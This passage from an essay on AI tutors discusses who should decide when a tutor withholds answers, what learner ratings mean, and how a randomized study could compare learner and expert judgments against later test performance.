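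The case for letting learners decide is that they know what they have tried, how much time they have and why they are asking. A student who has already solved five similar problems may only want to check the sixth. One who is lost may learn more from a full solution than from another hint. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of tutoring software in American schools, found significant benefits from hints and worked examples, and credits software that lets students choose when to use them. It also warns that students who manage their own learning less well may click through the hints to get the answer. Learners can always take their question to another chatbot, so a strict tutor may not get them to do the practice the teacher wanted.

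Teachers could reasonably decide on coursework, because they are responsible for what the grade certifies, while learners decide on work they set themselves. Teachers should tell students when the tutor will withhold answers and when it will stop withholding them, for instance after two real attempts. The standard for accuracy should not depend on what teachers or learners want.

Recording what the learner wants before the tutor answers helps explain a disagreement. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), students chose their goals before the chat from eight options, including hints without answers and final solutions. If a student asks for the final solution, gets a good hint and clicks thumbs down, the student was probably rejecting the tutor's policy of giving hints instead of solutions, so the developer shouldn't rewrite the hint.

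Research can settle part of the conflict. If withholding answers makes no difference to what students can do a week later, the teacher's case for it is much weaker. But if it raises scores by five marks and adds half an hour of work, people can still disagree about whether the gain is worth the extra time.

### A better comparison of learners and experts

A study could resolve much of the uncertainty about the two ratings by following the same answers from the learner's question to a later test. Researchers would pick answers at random before anyone rated them. Each learner would first say what they wanted and where they were stuck, then receive one of two possible answers at random.

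Learners and experts should answer the same questions:

- Is everything in this answer true, as far as you can tell?
- Does it deal with what the learner was stuck on?
- Is it clear what to do next?
- Does it give away too much, too little or about the right amount?

*Substance over Style* (2025) did something similar with 155 conversations between people and AI coaches. Experts read the transcripts and rated them on the same scales as the people who had been coached. The two groups agreed more about objective matters, such as goal setting, than about preferences. A study that asks only "Was this helpful?" could therefore find disagreement mostly because the question is vague.

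Experts should not know which tutor wrote an answer, how the learner rated it or how well the learner did later. They could grade each answer from the transcript alone and then again after reading the learner's note, which would show how often missing context changes a grade. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), two teachers scored students' first and final essays without knowing which draft they were reading, and each teacher saw the essays in a different random order. The same teacher scored both of a student's drafts, so a strict teacher could not distort the measured improvement.

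Both teachers scored 20 of those essays, too few to measure their agreement precisely. If two experts agree on 80% of 20 answers, that figure is uncertain by about 18 points either way, compared with less than 6 for 200 answers. Each expert should also grade some answers from every tutor, to allow for differences in how strictly the experts grade.

The researchers should record every answer that a learner saw, including those the learner did not rate. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that their usefulness ratings apply only to feedback that students received and rated. If 80% of learners give a rating and 75% of those approve, approval among all learners could be from 60% to 80%. Following up with a random sample of the learners who did not give a rating would narrow that range.

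About a week later, each learner would try a new problem on the same point without the tutor. A British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), similarly measured whether students got the first question of the next unit right. They did so 66% of the time after help from a human tutor with suggestions from Google's LearnLM, 61% after help from a human tutor alone and 56% after a fixed hint. The uncertainty ranges for the two tutored groups overlap. A question from the next unit may also test something the tutor didn't explain, so a new problem on the same point would be a better measure for single answers.

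Experts could grade the answers after this test, so that nobody would knowingly leave a student with an error while waiting for the result. The team would then correct any errors before the exam.

The study would need many learners because most of them approve of most answers. If 80% approve, the study would need about 1,200 learners with both a rating and a test result to detect the same gap in later success (60% against 50%). If a fifth of learners didn't rate the answer and a fifth of the rest missed the test, it would have to start with about 1,900. The Berkeley course has about 1,000 students a semester, so the study could recruit that many in a year if nearly everyone took part.
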